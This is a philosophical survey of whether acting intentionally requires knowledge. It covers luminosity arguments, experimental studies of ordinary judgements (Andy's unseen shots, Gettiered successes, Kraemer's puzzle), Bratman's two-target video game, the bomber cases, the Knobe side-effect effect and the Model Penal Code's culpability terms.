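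Their evidence is partly linguistic. It is normal to say that someone was walking intentionally but was not intentionally walking slowly, but bizarre to say that someone was walking intentionally but was not intentionally walking intentionally. They use their claim that intentionally doing something is always itself intentional to explain why examples of accidental lying are so hard to find. If lying is intentionally asserting something false, then people always lie intentionally. They treat trying similarly. A sleepwalker who pulls at his sister's locked door is in one sense trying to open it, but he can truthfully deny it the next morning, because "trying" also has a stronger sense, intentionally doing something to achieve a goal.

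If they are right, the Epistemic Condition implies the principle it was meant to replace. Suppose Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors. On their view, intentionally cleaning the floors is also something he is doing intentionally. The Epistemic Condition then requires him to know that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, so the original argument again leads to midnight.

A possible counterexample is a person who notices their own breathing and cannot go back to breathing unintentionally, so they seem to be breathing intentionally against their will. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis reply that this person intends only to distract themselves so that their breathing becomes unintentional. They do not intend to breathe unintentionally, which nobody could do on purpose. This reply removes the conflicting intention, but it does not show that the person is breathing intentionally on purpose,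 since they would rather not be breathing intentionally.

Another objection assumes that acting intentionally requires control, understood as success in all similar cases. Intentionally acting intentionally would then require success in all cases similar to those, which is a stricter requirement. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis reject the similarity test because someone whose pen has barely enough ink left can write their name intentionally, although they would fail with slightly less. They add that if control were instead success in all cases at least as normal as the actual one, repeating the requirement would not make it stricter, because any case at least as normal as one of those is also at least as normal as the actual case. They do not endorse this definition, which they think the pen example also refutes.

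The linguistic evidence is not decisive. For Beddor and Pavese, someone can do something intentionally without intentionally doing it intentionally at moments like 8:59, near the end of a gradual change. People hardly ever talk about such moments, so the oddness of a sentence about an ordinary walk is weak evidence about them. But Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis have a further reason to reject the Epistemic Condition. They describe someone who goes out on a pitch-black night to refill the household's water supply. The pump works, but the person's only evidence for this is the word of a landlord who often lies. They think the person is intentionally refilling the supply without knowing it. Pointing out that the refilling is still in progress does not answer this objection, because if the pump were broken, the refilling could not even have begun.

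### Rejecting the margin principle

Berker grants that knowledge must be safe but denies that the margin principle follows. Safety rules out only false beliefs in similar cases. If the woman who is warming up stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, so even her last true belief may be safe. The margin principle would follow if we also assumed that whenever she believes she feels cold at one moment, she still believes it at the next. But then she would still believe it at noon, when she feels hot.

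Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that people who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it contains a lot of marbles would be disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So even if the woman happens to stop believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, she could easily have gone on believing it a little longer and been wrong. Srinivasan concludes that defenders of luminosity must deny either that people have such dispositions or that situations a millisecond apart are very similar.

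Berker can reply that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may be so closely connected that nobody who has thought carefully about whether they feel cold can be wrong. Srinivasan answers, following Williamson, that the woman will still be almost as confident a moment later, when she no longer feels cold, and that so much misplaced confidence in such a similar case prevents her earlier belief from being knowledge. Others still defend luminosity. Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, argues that some conditions are luminous even if knowledge excludes such misplaced confidence. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, argues that mental events and processes may be luminous even if mental states are not.

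As Piñeros Glasscock points out, Berker's reply is much less plausible for actions than for feelings. Perhaps nobody who thinks carefully can wrongly believe that they feel cold, but Sisyphus can wrongly believe that the water is clean enough.

A defender of the Practical Knowledge Principle could instead say that when Sisyphus's intentional cleaning ends depends on his mind. Suppose that at six o'clock, while the water is still usable, he stops intending to clean the floors and only hopes to. His intentional cleaning then ends, and so does his belief that he is intentionally cleaning, so he is never wrong. Piñeros Glasscock answers that it can be hard to tell whether one still intends something or merely hopes for it. He compares Sisyphus to a man who often has delusions of memory. If people can only remember what really happened, then beliefs based on remembering are always true. But this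 man cannot tell his memories from his delusions, so he does not know even the things he really remembers.

Rejecting the margin principle therefore creates difficulties and may not save the Practical Knowledge Principle. Philosophers who keep safety, as Berker does, can still explain why the man in the field of fake barns does not know that he is looking at a barn, but they have to answer Srinivasan. Those who also reject safety need another explanation of why he does not know. Both groups still have to deal with Pujols's frequent failures.

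### Knowing that one is trying

Davidson required only that agents know what they are doing under some description. Piñeros Glasscock argues that even this requirement is too strong. He imagines scientists who give someone a drug at noon that slowly paralyses the fingers over about three hours, blindfold the person, and ask them to keep moving a finger. By five o'clock the finger has stopped, and the person knows this because they trust the scientists, although it feels to them as if the finger were moving. At some point during the afternoon, the finger must still be moving without the person knowing it. "Moving a finger" seems to be the most basic description of what they are doing, so there may be no other description under which they know it.

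An agent may still know that they are *trying* to move a finger. To test this, Piñeros Glasscock describes an exhausted patient who has agreed to keep moving a finger while lying in bed. As she falls asleep, her commitment weakens until she is no longer trying. He concludes that at some point she is still trying but is not in a position to know it. The Blog of the APA's *Action and Luminosity* gives a similar example about intention, in which someone decides at noon to go to a party at nine and spends the afternoon thinking about it while their resolve slowly fades.

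In the Blog of the APA's *Comment on "Action and Luminosity"*, Antonia Peacocke objects that anyone who believes they are trying to do something may thereby be trying to do it. Such a belief could not be false, so the margin principle would not apply to it. Piñeros Glasscock admits that his argument is weaker here, but he thinks people can be wrong about what they are trying to do. For example, a man might believe he is trying to help a friend and later realise, perhaps through psychoanalysis, that he was trying to hurt him. This example shows that people can misunderstand their motives. It is less clear that it shows that the patient could easily believe she was still trying to move her finger when she no longer was, as the argument requires.

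Peacocke also points out that paying attention to an action can change it, often by making success more likely. Paying attention to whether one feels cold, by contrast, is not supposed to change whether one does. Piñeros Glasscock replies that paying attention can also make people do worse, as when someone tries not to be awkward. In any case, Sisyphus already pays full attention all day, so the argument does not depend on what would happen if he started to.

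### Knowledge in normal cases

One can also allow exceptions to the Practical Knowledge Principle instead of weakening what the agent must know. Beddor and Pavese take Piñeros Glasscock's suggestion about the function of the will to mean that the principle holds in normal circumstances, when the will gives us practical knowledge as it is supposed to. They find similar suggestions in Schwenkler, Setiya and Lucy O'Brien. On this view, we can keep the margin principle and the claim that some acts are essentially intentional, and treat Sisyphus's last minutes of intentional cleaning as an exception.

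Beddor and Pavese object that the view no longer explains the cases that made a knowledge condition attractive, such as Fred's and Artemis's. Both lack practical knowledge, so neither is in normal circumstances, and the view does not imply anything about whether they act intentionally. A defender could answer that they do not act intentionally because they lack control. But if their lack of control can explain this without control being a form of knowledge, then knowledge usually accompanies intentional action without being part of what makes it intentional.

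It is also difficult to say which circumstances are normal. If they are those in which agents have practical knowledge, it is trivial that agents have it in normal circumstances. If they are the circumstances in which people usually act, Pujols is a counterexample, because there is nothing abnormal about an ordinary at-bat. This is a serious problem for Schwenkler, who thinks exceptions are very unusual, but less so for Piñeros Glasscock, who thinks people often act intentionally without knowing what they are doing. The will could have the function of giving us knowledge even if it often failed to, just as the function of a seed is to grow into a plant although most seeds never do. This claim is compatible with every counterexample in the debate, but for the same reason we cannot use it to infer that someone who is acting intentionally knows what they are doing.

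## What do ordinary speakers say when knowledge is missing?

Philosophers on both sides of this debate rely on judgements about cases, such as the judgement that the skilled carbon copier makes his copies intentionally, or that Bobby does not kill his uncle intentionally. Since a philosopher's theory may influence these judgements, two groups of researchers asked members of the public about similar cases. One group found that people often call an action intentional while denying that the agent knew about it. The other found that people are much less willing to call a success intentional when the agent's belief about how to achieve it is true only by luck.

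### Unseen shots and forgotten doors

Vekony and colleagues replaced Davidson's carbon-copy example because many people no longer know what carbon copies are. They recruited 250 American adults online and gave each of them one of five stories about Andy, who succeeds at a certain shot 92 per cent of the time. In one story, he is practising basketball free throws. Just as the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts off the power and thunder claps loudly, so he can neither see nor hear the ball go in. In another, as Andy putts at minigolf, a friend throws a black bag over his head and screams.

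Participants then rated three statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The researchers asked about awareness as well as knowledge because some philosophers might think awareness is enough. On average, participants gave 2.38 to the statement that Andy knew he was sinking the shot, 2.20 to the statement that he was aware of sinking it, and 5.06 to the statement that he sank it intentionally. Agreement that he acted intentionally was clearly above the midpoint of 4 in every story except the minigolf one, where the average was 4.40 and the difference from the midpoint could have been due to chance.

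Another 250 people read about Suzy, who does something out of habit while thinking about her day, much as Paul's driver signals without noticing. In one story, she locks her front door on her way to work, completely unaware of doing so, then goes back from her car to check whether she locked it. In others, she turns off a coffee machine or kisses her son goodbye. The average ratings were 3.32 for knowledge, 3.05 for awareness and 4.88 for intentional action.

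Many participants credited Suzy with knowledge or awareness even though the stories describe her as unaware. They may not have believed the description, or may have thought that she knew at the time and then forgot. Vekony and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without anyone who had answered 4 or higher on knowledge or awareness. The average for intentional action was 4.43 among the 148 people who denied that Suzy knew, 4.62 among the 166 who denied that she was aware, and 4.38 among the 133 who denied both. Chance would not easily explain why all three averages are above the midpoint, but 4.38 is close to neutral. The other 117 participants, who did not deny both, must have averaged about 5.45, so they were readier to say that Suzy acted intentionally.

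### Successes based on lucky beliefs

Pavese and colleagues had some participants read about an agent who acted on a Gettiered belief, while others read a matched story in which the agent's belief was not lucky. All participants rated, on a scale from -50 to 50, whether the agent knew the relevant fact, knew how to perform the action and performed it intentionally.

One story in Study 1 is modelled on Gettier's coins example. Alvin wants to congratulate whichever of his colleagues, Ed or Susan, has won a promotion. A trustworthy friend tells him it was Ed, and he thinks he remembers Ed's email address. He sends a message to that address, addressed to "Our New Supervisor". In fact, Susan got the promotion and the email address is hers. In the matched story, Alvin correctly believes both that Susan got the promotion and that the address is hers.

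The researchers designed the later studies to test other explanations of the result. People might have denied intentional action in Study 1 because of a deviant causal chain, so in Study 2 nothing interferes with the course of events. Alvin's company makes all its employees enter a lottery for a cruise, which he would hate to win. He picks one number out of a million and, as he expected, loses. In the matched story, he knows that the head of the company has fixed the result so that a different number will win.

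Losing a lottery may not be something a person can plan, so Study 3 used planned actions. In one case, Mary, a desert guide, leads a lost group north towards what looks like water. She has seen a mirage, but there happens to be a hidden pool in the same place. In another, Silvia, a wartime spy, has to send a signal at exactly 4 p.m. She sends it when her clock reads four. It is four, but the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier.

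The table shows the average in the matched story, followed by the average in the lucky one.

| Study | People analysed | Agent knew | Agent knew how | Agent acted intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Alvin's email and two similar stories | 478 | 33.41, then -13.64 | 39.96, then 3.78 | 43.06, then -9.82 |
| 2: losing the lottery | 157 | 42.12, then 15.38 | 38.97, then -6.70 | 43.65, then 2.14 |
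| 3a: Mary and the mirage | 159 | 9.27, then -26.32 | 18.11, then -19.43 | 28.30, then -10.78 |
| 3b: Silvia and the clock | 157 | 39.51, then -12.15 | 44.39, then 40.34 | 44.24, then 13.88 |
| 3c: Silvia, with a clearer question | 158 | 41.13, then -12.84 | 46.49, then 31.27 | 46.40, then 11.51 |

In Study 3b, the stopped clock made no clear difference to whether people thought Silvia knew how to send the signal on time. Pavese and colleagues suggest that participants took the question to be about what she usually knows how to do. When the researchers asked instead what she knew how to do on that Tuesday, using her device, they found a modest drop in attributions of know-how.

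Agreement that the agent acted intentionally fell by at least 30 points in every study. This supports the Knowledge Hypothesis as worded, but the answers about Silvia do not fit the strict reading. On average, people denied that she knew it was four o'clock but agreed that she intentionally sent the signal at exactly four. Their answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40 points in the lucky version of Study 3c, on a scale where it can hardly exceed 50.

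The lottery is a doubtful example of missing knowledge, because participants tended to agree that Alvin knew he would lose. They were close to neutral about whether he lost intentionally, and leaned slightly towards denying that he knew how to lose. Their doubts may therefore have had more to do with know-how than with knowledge of the outcome.

### Different kinds of knowledge

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Andy knows how to sink free throws but does not know that he is sinking the shot. Suzy knows that turning the key locks the door but does not notice that she is locking it. The answers about Andy and Suzy conflict with the Practical Knowledge Principle and the Epistemic Condition but not, as Pavese and colleagues point out, with the Knowledge Hypothesis.

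The experiments on lucky beliefs cannot show by themselves which kind of knowledge matters, because Mary knows neither that going north is a way to reach water nor that she is leading the group to water. The answers about Andy and Suzy make her ignorance of the means the better explanation.

Control may also explain both sets of answers. Andy is highly skilled, and Suzy locks her door every morning, whereas following a mirage is a bad way to find water. A philosopher who thinks control is enough for intentional action can say that people judged Andy to have control and Mary to lack it.

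### Sinking the shot and taking it

Andy can no longer affect the shot by the time the lights go out. Participants who agreed that he sank it intentionally may have meant only that he took it on purpose, hoping to sink it. Vekony and colleagues did not ask separately whether he took the shot intentionally.

Pavese, in *Factive Mindreading in the Folk Psychology of Action*, uses the same distinction to defend a knowledge condition. Participants may have called Andy's result intentional because they thought he knew he was positioning his arms and taking the shot in order to sink it. This explanation is plausible for Andy but less so for Suzy. Pavese says that people would probably credit her with knowing where to find her keys, but someone can know this without knowing that they are doing anything with them. Pavese also suggests requiring only that agents be in a position to know that they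 are taking the means, but this may not help either, since Suzy, like Paul's driver, has to look to find out.

A referee suggested to Pavese a version of the case in which the lights go out just before Andy lets go of the ball. It would then be much less clear that he sinks it intentionally. But he would have less control as well as less knowledge, so lower ratings would not show which of the two mattered.

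Followers of Anscombe could instead object to the question about knowledge. She thought she could know what she was writing even with her eyes shut, so darkness alone should not deprive Andy of practical knowledge. Participants may have taken the question to be whether he could tell that the ball had gone in, which would be speculative knowledge. Shepherd and Carter's argument from Pujols's frequent failures is also much weaker for someone who succeeds 92 per cent of the time. If Andy has practical knowledge in this sense, the answers about him do not refute Anscombe's view. The answers about Suzy are harder to explain away, because she was not paying attention to what she was doing.

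### A button that opens the right door

Later experiments on a puzzle named after Eric Kraemer bear on whether people separate an attempt from its result, and on whether they care about knowledge or only about reliability. In the puzzle, Brown needs to roll a six with a fair die to win a game, and he rolls one. People are more willing to say that he won intentionally than that he rolled a six intentionally, although the two were equally likely. Pavese and Henne, in *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*, propose that people think Brown knows more about how to win than about how to roll a six, since he knows that rolling a six would win the game.

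In one of Pavese and Henne's stories, Jane is on a game show and presses a button that opens one of ten doors at random. She knows that a car is behind door three and hopes to win it, and door three opens. Pavese and Henne gave 843 people this story or one of three similar ones and used the scale from -50 to 50. The average rating was -10.97 for whether the agent intentionally achieved the goal, such as winning the car, and -28.01 for whether the agent intentionally brought about the means, such as opening door three. Jane plainly presses the button on purpose, so people do not automatically call a result intentional just because the attempt was. This makes it less likely that the answers about Andy were only about his attempt.

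Pavese and Henne then changed the story so that the button always opens door three and Jane knows this. The ratings rose to 43.25 for winning the car and 44.37 for opening the door. In a third experiment the button always opened door three but Jane had no idea, and the ratings were -7.78 and -19.53. Her method was equally reliable in both experiments, so reliability alone cannot explain the difference. The answers are also a problem for Shepherd's account of control if we take it to describe ordinary judgement, because Jane would open door three every time she pressed the button.

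In the version where Jane knows about the button, participants read that she knew how to open door three, which may have influenced their answers. In a fourth experiment, with 598 people, Pavese and Henne wrote only that someone had told her about the button. The ratings for intentional action were again much higher than when she was unaware of it. They had predicted that telling her would also shrink the gap between the ratings for the car and the door, but they did not find clear evidence of this. They did find such evidence in a sixth experiment, but the agent's goal there was to kill someone, and moral judgement may also have affected the answers.

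These experiments separate knowledge from reliability, but not from true belief, because when Jane is unaware that someone has fixed the button, she does not believe that it will open door three. A further experiment could separate the two by having a stagehand tell her, as a joke, that the button always opens door three, not knowing that this is true. She would then have a Gettiered belief about a reliable method, like Bobby when the satellite's frequency is fixed. If people said that she did not open the door intentionally, this would be much stronger evidence for the Knowledge Hypothesis.

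### Question order and wording

Pavese and colleagues always asked first whether the agent knew the relevant fact, then whether the agent knew how, and then whether the agent acted intentionally. People who had just denied that Alvin knew the address might, to be consistent, have also denied that he acted intentionally. Pavese and colleagues therefore repeated the email story with the questions in random order and found the same pattern. Vekony and colleagues had randomized the order from the start. Pavese and Henne also ran an extra experiment in which each person rated only one statement, and the gap between means and goals remained.

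The wording of the stories is a more serious problem. In the lucky versions, participants read that Alvin loses the lottery "by pure luck", that Mary finds water "by incredible luck" and that Silvia succeeds "by pure luck". The matched stories contain no such phrases. Participants may have denied that these successes were intentional because they had read that the successes were lucky, whatever they thought about the agent's knowledge.

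The email story does not mention luck, but Alvin thinks he is writing to Ed, and his message reaches Susan. In the matched story, the message reaches the person he has in mind. People deny that Hamlet intentionally killed Polonius because Hamlet had someone else in mind, and they may have the same reason for denying that Alvin intentionally emailed the person who got the promotion.

Pavese and colleagues also used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how far one difference in people's answers accounts for another. They estimate that judgements about knowledge and know-how account for about a quarter of the drop in Study 1 and about three-quarters in the lottery study. However, this method cannot easily show which judgement comes first. Some people may deny that Alvin knew how because they already think he succeeded by luck.

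An earlier experiment by Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Shepherd seems to support the opposite view of know-how. They used a variant of Cath's light-bulb case. Pranksters have filled a library shelf with fake manuals, and Charlie happens to pick the only genuine one. Participants tended to agree that he knew how to change the bulb. Pavese and colleagues reply that participants without philosophical training also agreed that Charlie knew that the manual's method was a way to change the bulb, so these participants did not think he lacked knowledge of the means.

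Pavese adds that Charlie's belief is safe, because a fake manual would have given him a different belief. Pavese now says the same about Bob the pilot, after earlier treating him like Bobby. If Bob's belief is safe, he may know how planes are flown, and defenders of the Knowledge Hypothesis can accept that he flies intentionally. But then they can no longer cite him as someone whose Gettiered belief prevents him from acting intentionally.

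### How much weight do these judgements deserve?

Surveys like these would be of little use to philosophers if people used "intentionally" in very different ways. In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people largely agree about which behaviours are intentional, whether or not they receive a definition first. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, that support this finding. But people who agree about a list of behaviours may still disagree about unusual cases, as they did about Silvia.

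Vekony and colleagues accept that majority opinion among non-specialists cannot settle whether intentional action requires knowledge. They argue that philosophers who want to explain the ordinary concept of intentional action risk changing the subject if they depart too far from how people use it. Philosophers who think ordinary speakers are mistaken should therefore be able to explain what misleads them. The distinction between practical and speculative knowledge is one possible answer in Andy's case.

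Pavese and colleagues use their surveys partly to check that their own judgements are not a product of their theory, and partly to answer critics who reject the Knowledge Hypothesis as counterintuitive. The surveys make that objection harder to defend. But given the answers about Silvia, defenders of the strict reading cannot claim that ordinary judgement supports them either.

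## What must one establish before ascribing an intention to someone?

Participants in these surveys could read exactly what Alvin, Mary and Silvia wanted and believed, but jurors and other observers usually have to infer a person's desires and beliefs from what that person did and said. They also need to be clear about which claim they are trying to establish, because "she intended it", "she did it intentionally" and "she knew it would happen" can each be true when the other two are false.

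Someone can intend a result that never happens, or that happens by accident. Bobby intends to kill his uncle with a bomb, and it kills him, but it goes off only because a satellite happens to use the right frequency. If Gibbons is right, Bobby did not kill his uncle intentionally. Bobby's diary might prove that he intended to kill his uncle, but investigators would also have to find out how the bomb went off to determine whether he killed him intentionally.

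A person can intend to do something without expecting to do it. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) gives the example of an absent-minded cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home. He knows how often he forgets such things, so he does not believe that he will stop, but he still plans to.

### Trying for two targets

It is harder to see how someone could do something intentionally without intending to do it. Many philosophers have thought this impossible, a position Bratman calls the Simple View. If they are right, an observer who has established that a woman did something intentionally can infer that she intended to do it. Bratman argues against the Simple View with the case of a video game player who tries for two incompatible goals.

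A player steers a "missile" towards a target. The game is difficult and the player doubts that the missile will hit, but if it does hit because of the player's skill, the player has hit the target intentionally. Now suppose the player is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and if both missiles are about to hit, the machines shut down. There is a reward for hitting either target. The player knows all this and tries for both, since this gives a better chance of hitting one, and hits target 1. Bratman then argues as follows:

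1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. So, if the Simple View is true, the player intended to hit target 1.
3. The player treated the two targets alike, and so must also have intended to hit target 2.
4. It is irrational to intend two things that one knows one cannot both do.
5. But the player is not irrational.
6. So the Simple View is false.

The fourth step depends on what intentions are for. People form them largely to coordinate their activities, and a plan they cannot carry out as a whole is little use for this. Unlike intentions, desires can conflict without making someone irrational. For example, someone can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one.

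Bratman concludes that the player hits target 1 intentionally while intending only something like trying for each target. One could object that the player intentionally hits only "one of the two targets", which the player did intend. Bratman accepts this description of someone with a single gun who can only shoot in the general direction of two targets close together. But the player steers each missile by watching that missile's target, and stops on seeing that target 1 in particular has been hit.

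He also suggests roughly sufficient conditions for doing something intentionally. The person wants to do it and for that reason intends to try, does it while carrying out this intention and in the way they were trying to, and succeeds because of their skills. Someone can meet all of these while doubting that they are succeeding, as Bratman thinks the player and Davidson's carbon copier do.

Defenders of the Simple View can deny that it is irrational to intend to hit each target. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, gives some of their reasons, such as the claim that trying to do something entails intending to do it. Núñez then formulates a weaker rule that they could accept, which says it is irrational to intend two things if one believes that *intending* the first would prevent the second. The player can satisfy this rule because intending to hit target 1 does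 not guarantee hitting it, so the player could still hit target 2. If target 1 were so easy that the player was sure to hit it, intending to hit it would prevent the player from hitting target 2, and the rule would forbid having both intentions.

This rule saves the Simple View, but it conflicts with Bratman's principle that if it is rational to intend each of two things, it should not be irrational to intend to do both. The player could not rationally intend to hit both targets. Defenders can still repeat McCann's objection that Bratman adds intention-like states unnecessarily, since being set on hitting target 1 guides the player's reasoning and movements just as an intention would. On either view, an observer can conclude from the intentional hit that the player was trying to hit target 1, but not that the player expected to hit it or had given up on target 2.

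### The terror bomber and the strategic bomber

Philosophers often use two bomber pilots to distinguish intending a result from foreseeing it. The terror bomber drops a bomb to kill civilians and so frighten the enemy into surrendering. The strategic bomber drops the same bomb to destroy a munitions factory, knowing that it will kill the civilians inside. Both know that the civilians will die, but only the terror bomber intends their deaths.

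An observer could ask the pilots what they would do if the civilians left before the raid. The strategic bomber would go ahead, while the terror bomber would look for another target. Bratman's account of intention suggests similar tests. Someone who intends a result tends to work out how to bring it about and adjusts what they are doing to make sure it happens. A marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down her sneakers does neither, so she doesn't intend to wear them down.

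Showing that someone had a use for a result does not establish that they intended it. Núñez discusses a case, which John Broome adapted from Frances Kamm, in which the dose of morphine a doctor must give to relieve a patient's pain will also kill the patient. The doctor wants to admit someone else, and the hospital will have no free bed unless a patient dies. The doctor can rely on the death to free the bed without intending the death, because the morphine will cause it anyway.

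Suppose a bomber knows that the raid will both destroy the factory and kill the civilians, that either result would make the enemy surrender, and that the two results are equally valuable to her. Her knowledge and preferences don't settle which result she is aiming at. One answer is that she is aiming at the result she is committed to bringing about. Critics reply that this commitment could cause the factory's destruction through a deviant causal chain, for example by giving her a nervous tremor that releases the bomb, and that the destruction would then not be an "intended consequence". But "intended consequence" here means something she brought about intentionally. She still intended to destroy the factory, so the example doesn't show that commitment is the wrong account of intending.

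Another proposal is that the difference lies in which know-how she exercises. She knows both how to destroy the factory and how to kill the civilians by releasing the bomb. If she is using her knowledge of how to destroy the factory, then releasing the bomb is part of her destroying it, just as cracking an egg is part of Vashti's making a soufflé. In that case, she destroys the factory intentionally and merely knows that the deaths will follow. The know-how must also suit the actual situation. If one gust of wind blows an arrow off course and another blows it back, the archer hits the target intentionally only if the archer knows how to hit it in that wind.

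This proposal fits the view that intentional action requires know-how, and it explains why having the know-how is not enough. But it also implies that the deaths are accidental in some sense, even though the bomber knew they would follow in nearly all similar situations. And since her movements are the same whichever know-how she exercises, it seems only her purpose could determine which one that is. An observer would then have to know her aim before applying the proposal.

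### Harmful and helpful side effects

The strategic bomber does not intend to kill the civilians, but it doesn't follow that she kills them unintentionally. Bratman thinks that if a runner's sneakers are a family heirloom, and she is aware during the race that she is wearing them down, she does so intentionally without intending to. He explains this by saying that we use "intentionally" partly to pick out what people are responsible for, and we hold people responsible for bad results they foresaw.

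*Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) tested how people judge side effects. In one story, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In a second pair of stories, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders soldiers into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, also by Knobe, presented the chairman stories to more people, asking some whether he had acted intentionally and others whether it was his intention to harm or help the environment.

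| Story and question | People in the study | "Yes" for harm | "Yes" for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman: did he do it intentionally? | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant: did he do it intentionally? | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Chairman, later study: did he do it intentionally? | 63, divided between this question and the next | 87% | 20% |
| Chairman, later study: was it his intention? | As above | 29% | 0% |

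Only about 16 people in the later study answered each question about each story, but the gap between 87 and 29 per cent is too large to put down to chance. Most people apparently think that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, although it was not his intention to harm it. Knobe and Burra, in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, suggest that people judge someone's intention from their state of mind, but judge whether an action was intentional partly from whether it was good or bad.

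The chairman knows that he will help the environment in the "help" story just as well as he knows that he will harm it in the "harm" story, so his knowledge cannot explain why people's answers differ. The answers to the "help" story also suggest that, for most people, knowingly bringing something about is not enough for doing it intentionally. These answers are compatible with all of the knowledge conditions, since those make knowledge necessary but not sufficient for intentional action.

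Knobe first suggested that blame explains the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. However, Mark Phelan describes an executive who approves a plan knowing that it will lower sales in New Jersey while raising profits overall. People tend to think that he lowered the sales intentionally, although doing so was not morally wrong.

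Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed that people call the harm intentional because denying it would suggest that the chairman was not to blame. Knobe tested this by asking 77 people whether it sounded right to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment "in order to increase profits". We normally give such reasons only for intentional actions. On a scale from -3 to 3, the average was 0.6 for harming and -1 for helping. The difference counts against the proposal, although the average for harming was not far from neutral.

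Others have suggested that an emotional reaction to the harm distorts people's judgement. According to The Psychologist, researchers have ruled this out, because people with damage to a brain area crucial for such reactions give the same pattern of answers.

In a later explanation quoted by Yale Scientific, Knobe says that people place an action on a scale of how intentional it is, and move the threshold for calling it intentional depending on its moral status. We expect people to want to avoid harming the environment, so the chairman's indifference seems more at odds with our expectations when he harms it. Cova, Dupoux and Jacob, in *On Doing Things Intentionally*, argue instead that "intentionally" has three meanings, and that the context, including what people expect of the agent, determines which meaning people use. Both explanations imply that a witness who calls the harm intentional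 may mean only that the chairman foresaw it and went ahead anyway.

People judge groups in much the same way. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced the chairman with a company's board and asked people to rate, from 0 to 8, how far they agreed that the board acted intentionally. The average rating was 7.48 when the board harmed the environment and 1.29 when it helped. In another version, every member personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the board approved it in the interests of the company and its shareholders. About 76 per cent of people still said the board intentionally harmed the environment, compared with 23 per cent who said it intentionally helped. So an observer who follows ordinary usage can't infer from "the board did it intentionally" that any member wanted it to happen.

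### The Model Penal Code

Criminal lawyers define such differences more precisely. The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, and *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) finds that its culpability provisions have had the most influence on American criminal law. Section 2.02 distinguishes four kinds of culpability. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk. The terror bomber therefore kills the civilians purposely, and the strategic bomber kills them knowingly.

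Beddor and Pavese suggest that section 2.02 reflects a knowledge condition on intentional action. They say that its requirements for culpability include acting knowingly. They think a plausible explanation is that acting culpably entails acting intentionally, and that people act intentionally only if they know what they are doing.

The text of the Code does not support this. The four kinds of culpability are alternatives, and if the definition of an offence doesn't specify one, recklessness is enough. A driver who ignores a serious risk of killing someone can be culpable for a death that he neither intended nor expected. The Code also defines "intentionally" as "purposely", not as "knowingly". Someone who shoots at a distant enemy to kill him, and succeeds, has killed purposely even if she thought she would probably miss. A person can also act purposely with respect to the circumstances of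 an act if they merely hope that those circumstances exist.

The rule about substituting one kind of culpability for another also suggests that a person can act purposely without acting knowingly. Where an offence requires a person to have acted knowingly, a prosecutor can instead prove that they acted purposely. This rule would be redundant if acting purposely entailed acting knowingly. Even where the Code requires knowledge of a fact, awareness that the fact is highly probable is usually enough, so the Code's "knowledge" is weaker than the knowledge philosophers have in mind.

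Section 2.02 fits the view that intentional action requires a conscious aim much better than the view that it requires knowledge of success. Beddor and Pavese could point out that if a result is someone's conscious object, they must at least be aware of what they are aiming at, but the carbon copier is aware of that too.

Some codes define "intentionally" differently. Under a model code published by the United States Institute of Peace, a person acts intentionally if they act purposely or knowingly. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* defines "intent" in terms equivalent to knowledge. Its example of someone who acts knowingly is a bomber who would prefer not to injure a night guard but is practically certain that the guard will die. Legislators can evidently define "intent" to suit the offences they want to punish, so their definitions are weak evidence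 about what intentional action is.

### What does ignorance rebut?

Under section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code, ignorance is a defence if it shows that the person lacked the state of mind that the offence requires. Judges therefore have to ask what the person did not know and which state of mind this rules out. The same questions are useful when ascribing intentions outside the courtroom.

| What the agent did not know | Example | Did the agent intend it? | Did the agent do it intentionally? |
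|---|---|---|---|
| That the action had this effect at all | Davidson's man at the switch, who alerts a prowler | No | No |
| That the attempt was succeeding | The skilled carbon copier with one attempt | Yes, according to Davidson | Disputed |
| How the plan would really work | Bobby and the satellite | Yes | No, according to Gibbons |
| Which means would work | Fred, who guesses the reactor code | At least to try | No |

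Ignorance most undermines an ascription of intention when the agent has no idea that the result could follow. The man at the switch can't have been aiming to alert a prowler if it never occurred to him that one was there. He also differs from Bratman's runner, who knows that the race is wearing down her sneakers, though this is only a side effect. An observer who claims that someone intentionally caused a side effect in this way has to show that the person foresaw it. If the person was aiming at the result, evidence of that aim can establish the intention without showing that they expected to succeed.

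*§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* describes a woman who plants a bomb on a plane to kill her husband. The bomb fails to go off, so she can't have known that it would kill him, but she is guilty of attempting to murder him because killing him was her aim. She is also guilty of attempting to murder the other passengers if she believed that they would die.

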